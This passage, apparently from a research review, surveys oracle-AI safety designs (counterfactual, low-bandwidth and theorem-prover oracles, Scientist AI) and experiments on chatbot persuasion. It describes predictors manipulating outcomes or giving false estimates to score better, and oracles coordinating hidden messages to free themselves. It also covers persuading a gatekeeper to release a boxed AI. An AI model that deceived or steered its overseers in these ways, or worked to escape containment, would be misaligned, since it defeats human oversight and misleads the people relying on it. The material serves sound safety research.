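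*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for this kind of manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found that the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no events, rules can be designed to bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to a self-confirming forecast, if the forecaster's influence is bounded. The paper proved that this is impossible when there are more than two possible outcomes.

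Asking about the options before choosing one does not solve the problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which a decision-maker asks an adviser how likely two actions are to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the adviser answers honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, whose outcome is hard to predict. If the adviser claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict because it will probably fail. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, lying improves the adviser's expected score from about −0.69 to −0.56. Because the decision-maker never takes the first action, there is no outcome to check the false estimate against.

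This adviser does use persuasion in the broad sense, since it deceives the decision-maker, but it can do so without eloquence by giving one wrong number that the decision-maker believes. Hudson proposes making several predictors compete and scoring each relative to the others. If one steers events towards something easier to predict, its rivals benefit equally, so it gains no advantage. In a small simulated environment, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

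Hudson also explains how a predictor might exploit its influence even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. A model could learn from purely historical data, which its forecasts did not affect, and then generalise badly to a setting where it knows its forecasts affect outcomes. The same worry applies to the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove what an oracle would do if it maximised their reward, but training might produce a system that pursues something else.

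### What a counterfactual oracle can answer

In *Contest*, a 2019 announcement, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without adding to the risk.

A question for the counterfactual oracle must be about something an automated grader can measure. "Will this medical treatment work?" is a good question only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure happens, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. People must also do without the answer in those cases, however urgently they want it. Asking a second oracle the same question would not solve this, because the first oracle might predict this and then forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

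The answers also describe a world without the oracle's advice, which makes them more useful for some purposes than others. If a health ministry asks how many people will die in an epidemic, the counterfactual answer estimates the deaths that would occur if the ministry received no forecast. This helps the ministry decide whether to act. If it then acts and saves many of those people, the forecast will look badly wrong. The forecast is also a poor guide to how many hospital beds the country will need after the warning.

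An oracle could save researchers years of work by predicting the paper they would eventually have written without its help. It would have no reason to add manipulation of its own, but it would reproduce any errors or manipulation the real paper would have contained, because it is rewarded for matching that text.

### A short list of permitted answers

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers before it receives its reward, so its safety comes from having few answers to choose from. Its designers list the allowed answers and leave out any that are likely to free it. The most restrictive list has only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping every answer shorter than that. The scheme's weak point is that they offer no method for making this estimate.

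The reward must be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across several answers, each harmless alone.

Running several oracles can bring back the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 2⁵ = 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but together the oracles could then send any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked that all of these are safe. There is no problem if the designers can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a message that frees them both.

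Self-fulfilling predictions also return, because people read the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that picks the share that will perform best over the next week. It scores 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if its choice comes last and something in between otherwise. Suppose that, without a recommendation, share A would rise by 4%, share B by 3% and all others by less, and that the oracle's recommendation adds 2 percentage points to either A or B. Whichever of the two it names will come first, so both answers score 1 and the oracle's choice determines which company benefits. If its recommendation added only half a point, A would win whichever of the two it named. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

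Some questions have no natural measure of success. If a funder asks an oracle which research project is most promising and then supports only that one, there is nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The funder can judge this subjectively, so the oracle can help even with goals that people recognise only when they see them. But because the reward depends on the funder's judgement, the oracle also has an incentive to choose whichever project will most impress the funder.

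### How a yes-or-no oracle could still do harm

Restricting an oracle to "yes" and "no" limits each answer, but a user can ask many questions. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and a patient user could extract a whole document one bit at a time. This is mainly a danger of misuse, and an episodic reward does not prevent it, because the user, not the oracle, combines the answers.

A one-bit answer can also matter a great deal if the question is important. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue, Alice keeps proposing tighter restrictions on an oracle and Bob finds fault with them. When she limits its output to a few bits, he asks what anyone could do with so little. She suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that an untrustworthy oracle could use that answer to steer the future towards a hostile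 AI.

Bob's scenario assumes an extraordinarily capable and far-sighted machine, but the same problem arises in more ordinary cases. A pharmacist who asks whether a dose is safe can do serious harm after a wrong "yes". Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers helps a good deal against persuasion, because the oracle cannot compose a clever message. It does not help when people have already decided to do whatever the oracle recommends. The danger then depends on what they ask and what they will do with each answer, much more than on the answer's length.

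### Proofs that need no trust in their author

Some long answers don't require trust because readers can check them. Anyone can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them. Mathematical proofs make it possible to check answers to much harder questions. An interactive theorem prover is a program that mechanically checks whether each step of a proof follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is valid even if the oracle that produced it is hostile.

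Sarma and Hay regard computer algebra systems, which do tasks such as calculating integrals and solving equations, as primitive oracles for mathematics. Unlike theorem provers, they normally give results without proofs, so users have to trust them, and some of these systems have known defects. Sarma and Hay recommend combining the two kinds of software so that a theorem prover can certify the results. They argue that a more capable AI could otherwise exploit flaws in its mathematical components to give answers that people find hard to verify.

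When a machine checks the oracle's answer, the user relies on the axioms and the checking program, which other people can inspect and which the oracle did not write. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the oracle or be persuaded by it. If the user only wants to know whether a statement is true, nobody has to read the proof. The dialogue between Alice and Bob is named after this kind of machine, which deals only with what can be proved from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics.

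The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. A proof that a program meets its specification does not protect against a mistake in the specification. An oracle could also withhold a proof it had found, and "no proof found" could steer research just as "undetermined" could in the 2012 paper. The greatest limitation is that most practical questions, such as how a patient will respond to a drug, cannot be settled by proof.

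### Scientist AI

The most developed recent attempt to build a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. It aims to answer practical questions that proofs cannot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a design in which one component generates explanations of how the world works and another uses them to calculate the probability that a proposed answer is correct. Each question should have a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have.

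The same paper acknowledges that the system can again choose among answers if several predictions would each come true once published. One of its remedies, which resembles the counterfactual oracle, is to ask what would happen if the system's output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. The system also keeps no memory from one question to the next. But if the hypothetical premise contradicts what the system has learned, the premise has a probability of zero, and the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the mathematics, so the system regains the choice that the design was meant to remove.

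In the 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues, the system learns from a fixed set of data, and training does not reward it for the effects of its predictions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that the system can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not improve its training score. They argue that this removes the incentive to manipulate people or conceal information.

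Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a line. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance that the marker moves right, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +10 without making an inaccurate forecast, by giving 75% whenever the marker was to the left of that point and 25% whenever it was to the right. The training condition rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it gives a 75% chance of moving right at −3, it must give a 75% chance of moving left at +3. The predictor could still steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not protect against such targets.

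Before releasing a prediction, the 2026 system checks whether it would still be right once people had read it. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company, this rule gives a profit forecast of 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle gives 6. The newer forecast is right partly because people read it, and the company then makes 10.5. With the counterfactual oracle, the company makes 7.8, so that forecast is wrong once people read it. Neither system aims to raise the profit, but designers have to choose between a forecast that is accurate after people read it and one that changes the profit less.

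If several predictions would be self-fulfilling, ordinary software outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. It might prefer the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The choice is still not neutral. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for a startup carry the same risk of harm, somebody has to decide which one the investors will see.

The system can also withhold an answer. It estimates the risk of a specified harm with and without releasing the prediction, and it abstains when the difference in log-odds reaches a set limit. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. The paper assumes that staying silent is the cautious option and says that cases where silence carries risk need separate analysis.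 The 2012 paper recognised that repeated silence could also steer research.

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is small if dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar training error and if training does not make them much more common. They argue for both conditions but do not prove them. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to miss the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations, or 10,000 times in all. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem does not rely on independence, and real errors would probably not be independent. A predictor that generally underrated the danger of emotional dependence could make all 10,000 errors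 for that reason.

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a long campaign to escape human control. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it would not cover the pharmacist's overdose if the oracle had simply got the dose wrong.

Lu and Bengio would also use the predictor as a check on autonomous AI agents. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness. Other software would compare those estimates with safety limits and could then allow the installation. The predictor would still only answer questions, but a program could act on its answers before anyone had read them.

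## Experiments pitting chatbots against expert human persuaders

When Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended short answers in 2012, nobody could test whether brevity would make a machine less persuasive. Chatbots later made the experiment possible, and by the end of 2026 more than 100,000 people had taken part in studies of AI persuasion.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 review that pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The review did not settle how a newer chatbot would compare with professional or prize-winning persuaders.

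### The contest

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted chatbots against expert human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. Most of the team worked at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they tested the persuaders on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

The first three experiments were about politics. Each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a partner who was trying to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner and did not tell them which. After the discussion, which typically lasted 14 minutes, the participant rated the position again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral. A persuader's effect is the difference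 between its group's final agreement and the control group's, adjusted for where people started. If the control group ended at 50 and the persuader's group at 60, the effect would be 10 percentage points.

The AI side consisted of six models from four companies, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue mainly with information. The human side came in several grades:

- Random laypeople: 132 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received a £10 bonus.
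- Selected laypeople: the 87 strongest performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- Elite debaters: 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and held about five practice conversations.
- Professional canvassers: 19 people from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

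All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, and the bonus was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

After the debaters lost to the AI, 43 of them returned for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

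| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of these leads are measured from the AI's average across all three political experiments, about 12.9 points. The lead over the coached debaters is measured only from the AI's result in their own experiment, which was slightly higher. By this stricter measure, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The debaters' own improvement, about one point, was too small to distinguish from chance.

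No individual matched the AI either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments.

The chat interface suited the AI better than its opponents. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers usually work face to face, where their voice and manner may help them. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that all the persuaders were strangers to their audience, and a friend or family doctor might do better. The result is limited to typed conversation between strangers, but a boxed AI and a newly appointed gatekeeper would also be strangers typing to each other.

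### Why the AI won

The most obvious difference between the two sides was how fast they wrote. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second.

To find out whether this mattered, the second experiment included a throttled AI that wrote messages about as short and as slow as the debaters'. Software delayed each message by about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because the models followed instructions about it only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day:

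requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If E is 54 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, the next request is for (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words. By the end, the throttled AI averaged 55 words per message.

The chatbot's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and felt understood fell by about half as much.

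This is strong evidence that throughput gave the AI its lead, because participants were randomly assigned to the throttled version. Hackenburg and colleagues go further and suggest that persuasiveness depends on the number of claims made. Across 13 sets of conversations with different human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could detect no remaining difference between humans and AI.

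The evidence for this second step is weaker. Throttling changed the length and speed of the AI's replies along with the number of claims, so the result does not show how much each mattered. The number of claims also matches persuasiveness imperfectly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, implying about five afterwards. The throttled AI made about 12 and did no better. It is also unclear why extra claims would help. Each might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that moves a particular reader. Readers might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

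The idea came from an earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than one percentage point. The paper predicted that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly.

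The same instructions do not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested them in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found no overall benefit. Claude, Gemini and Grok became at most slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1's persuasive effect dropped from 17.1 points to 12.7.

### What throttling leaves

The throttled AI is a test of the 2012 proposal. Throttling reduced its effect by 4.2 points out of about 13.8, or roughly 30%. This removed its advantage over expert debaters, but it still moved opinions by almost 10 points, as much as debaters who had done about 16 hours of paid research on the issues and eight hours of coaching.

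The 2012 paper also advised against long conversations, and the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much that would reduce persuasion. Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of chatting. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that a message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

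These limits are much looser than restricting an oracle to "yes" or "no", which none of these experiments tested. A one-word answer has no room for a list of claims. For longer answers, the results suggest that designers would have to cap them well below the length of an ordinary human message to get much protection against persuasion.

### Readers and false claims

Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from them.

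In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker judged 81% of the AI's claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue using information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

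Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the true side had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and afterwards trusted AI more than those who heard the case against it.

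Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the effect on belief. The instruction works only if the model obeys it, so it is better suited to a chatbot that someone is misusing than to an oracle with its own aims. A correction can come from an independent source, but it has to arrive before the reader does something irreversible.

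These participants were much like the pharmacist who works through an oracle's calculation and misses the error. They had reasons for changing their minds, but those reasons depended on facts they took on trust. The same conversation involved both persuasion and trust, and training people to spot bad reasoning would not have exposed a false statistic.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Policy positions that few people think about should be easier to shift than a choice between presidential candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied candidate preferences around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates and shifted preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in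 *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is well below the effects on policy opinions, although the comparison is rough because the studies differ.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in a study of 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, so their figures are not directly comparable with average movements along a scale. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 figure is an adjusted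 estimate from an earlier study, because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the advertisement.

The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words to a reader who had to reply. Part of its advantage must come from holding people's attention for longer. This matters to a campaign because voters can ignore a chatbot, and the effects look much weaker in ordinary use. A gatekeeper whose job is to read an oracle's answers is less free to ignore them.

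### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the political experiments rate the same positions again, about ten months later for most and five months later for some. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The 2025 study had found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect declines steeply over the first months and that a small part of it remains.

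The remainder is small but informative, because participants who had only been inattentive, or had said what the researchers seemed to want to hear, would have had little reason to give shifted answers most of a year later.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that changes voters' minds in January needs the change to last until polling day, or it has to talk to the same voters again. Someone who wants a box opened, as in Tuxedage's game with SoundLogic, needs the other person to agree for only a few minutes.

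### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

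Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated larger amounts. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made a new decision. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on that decision.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donations. The objection is fair, because participants were deciding about money they had just received and none gave more than £1. The experiment still shows that AI can influence a small real choice as well as an answer on a questionnaire.

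*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and facial recognition. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

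The second experiment compared eight strategies. Arguments based on information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. A model that could mix all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how far each version of the conversation moved opinions and how many signatures it produced. This does not prove that the two are unrelated. The comparison covered only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. The more useful result is that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly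 from people who had.

Getting someone to act may therefore require little change in their opinions. If a person already dislikes facial recognition, the conversation only has to give them an occasion to sign a petition against it and perhaps a reason to do it now. This is still persuasion, because it changes what the person is willing to do, but a questionnaire about their opinions might show almost no change. Similarly, much of Lemoine's belief in LaMDA came from Lemoine himself.

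### A gatekeeper asked for a dangerous favour

None of these experiments asked anyone to break a rule or run a serious risk. Participants could change their minds about a policy without losing anything or answering to anyone, whereas a gatekeeper deciding whether to release an AI has instructions, colleagues, a job to lose and some idea of what could go wrong. The experiments also used issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, but a gatekeeper may regard releasing the AI as simply forbidden.

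An average shift also does not show how many people would go from refusing to agreeing, which a laboratory keeping an AI in a box needs to know because a single one may be enough. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, in which case a gatekeeper who started at 5 out of 100 would end at 18 and still refuse. It could also mean that one person in five moved by 65 points and nobody else moved.

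Participants who firmly disagreed at the start were not obviously harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. The difference may be partly because people who start low have more room to move up the scale. The 2025 study estimated that its most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move the average participant by 15.9 points and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

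Other features of the experiments may make the danger look smaller than it is. A gatekeeper might talk to the same system for months, and a hostile system would not respect the ethical limits researchers place on their chatbots. Linch argues that practical and ethical constraints make it hard to bring out a model's full persuasive ability in laboratory studies, and that published studies lag behind the newest models.

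A low score on a persuasion test is weak evidence that a model poses little risk. In the 2025 study, researchers had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9 without making the model larger. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using decisions about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, so counting those tactics is not a reliable substitute for measuring persuasion. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a score from policy debates is an uncertain guide to how well a model could influence decisions about computer access.

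A gatekeeper knows that the other party is a machine, but this may help less than one would expect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had said that an AI's position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change it. A gatekeeper who listens to an oracle's arguments without answering them could likewise become easier to persuade.

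AI's lead over skilled humans in typed debate supports the box games' assumption that a machine would eventually outdo a human playing the AI. The experiments barely measure how well a gatekeeper would resist a forbidden request. The petition results suggest that anyone choosing gatekeepers should find out what candidates already want as well as how stubbornly they argue, because a stubborn person who privately believes that the AI deserves its freedom would be a poor choice.

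### A warning before the conversation

Training might make readers harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph lesson in an experiment with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read the lesson before talking to a chatbot that would argue against their political views. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

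Across two experiments, the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. The pooled reduction was only 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, because attitudes in one of the experiments moved little even without the warning. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference.

Whether a warning makes a message less persuasive seems to depend on what the warning says. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labeling political messages as AI-written did not significantly weaken them, even though almost all the participants believed the labels. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people were told it was politically biased. Readers apparently become more careful when they learn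 that a writer may have a motive, but not when they learn only that it is a machine.

Warned participants still changed their views. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election studies by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences. Professional gatekeepers would get far more training than a one-paragraph warning, but nobody has shown how much further that would reduce the AI's effect. Orchinik and Rand also caution that their warning might work differently for factual beliefs than for political opinions.

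The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI as a whole. Orchinik and Rand see this as encouraging, because people who distrusted every answer would lose the benefit of the accurate ones. But a warning that doesn't significantly reduce general trust would probably do little to stop readers from acting on an AI's answers simply because they trust it.

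## Persuasion outside the laboratory: an eight-week trial and the 2026 US election

Participants in the laboratory experiments had agreed to talk with a partner who would try to change their minds. Most people who open a chatbot want something else, such as help with an email or a recipe. Anyone trying to influence them through the chatbot would have to wait for an opportunity, and it was unclear how much of the laboratory effect would remain under those conditions.

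### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, whom he randomly assigned to three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it, without revealing that it was doing so.
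- The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the two effects would be about 1 and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

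People in the overt group, who came from the same pool, changed their views a lot after one conversation, roughly as much as people do in the laboratory. The small result therefore can't be explained by unusually stubborn participants or by a kind of policy on which nobody changes their mind. Kalla, who had worked on the study by Chen and colleagues in which chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements, now concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

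The openness of the overt conversation is unlikely to explain its success, because neither of two studies found that disclosing persuasive intent makes an AI more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them and detected no change in the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy positions, found that disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive.

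A likelier explanation is that an AI can present far more evidence in an open debate. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief by only 3.8 points out of 100, while an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced it by 11.6 points. A chatbot that slips a remark into a conversation about household bills can't supply many facts before the user moves on.

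### What the trial leaves open

The effect of 0.034 standard deviations is an average over everyone in the covert group, including anyone who never mentioned the economy. If the topic came up for only one user in ten, the chatbot could have produced this average by moving each of those users by 0.34 standard deviations, which would make its covert arguments nearly as powerful as the open debate. If the topic came up for everyone, the arguments were weak. In the first case, a chatbot that steered conversations towards the economy, which Kalla's did not do, could have a larger average effect.

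The trial also can't distinguish a very small effect from none. If each of the three groups had about 1,050 people, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it. Either way, the trial rules out an effect close to that of the open conversation, but a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could matter in a close election if it reached every voter.

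Timing may have widened the gap. The overt group had its conversation at the end of the eight weeks, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old, and laboratory effects fade steeply over months. The trial also measured attitudes to only one economic policy, so it would not have detected attachment to a model. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o had formed that kind of attachment through ordinary use, without any hidden argument.

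### Getting people to listen

Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. Laboratory studies pay people to receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combined survey experiments with a simulation of real campaigning to account for both steps. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the resulting estimates as $48 to $75 for each voter a chatbot persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A campaign would welcome a saving of roughly a quarter to a half, but it is hardly a new kind of power. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, says that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

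Voters may also resent AI outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and in whether it used a human or a chatbot. People in both countries judged the chatbot less acceptable than a human and more threatening to their autonomy. It also made them more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and less trusting of the organisation behind it. Openly persuasive contact had similar effects.

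However, the chatbot did not consistently reduce people's stated willingness to take part. The experiment therefore gives a campaign reason to worry about its reputation, but it is weaker evidence that voters would refuse to talk to a chatbot. Participants were also reacting only to a description, and someone who dislikes the idea of a campaign chatbot might still answer one.

A persuader could reach more people if the people it convinced passed the message on. Costello and colleagues asked participants in their conspiracy experiments to write mock social media posts. Conversations against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while conversations in favour of one had little effect, even though both kinds had changed what people believed. If real posts follow the same pattern, people would often not spread a false belief they acquired from a chatbot.

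### Advertisements and text messages in the midterms

Campaigns used AI-generated ads to reach voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reports that spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times what it was in the 2024 elections, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. An earlier count, in Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI.

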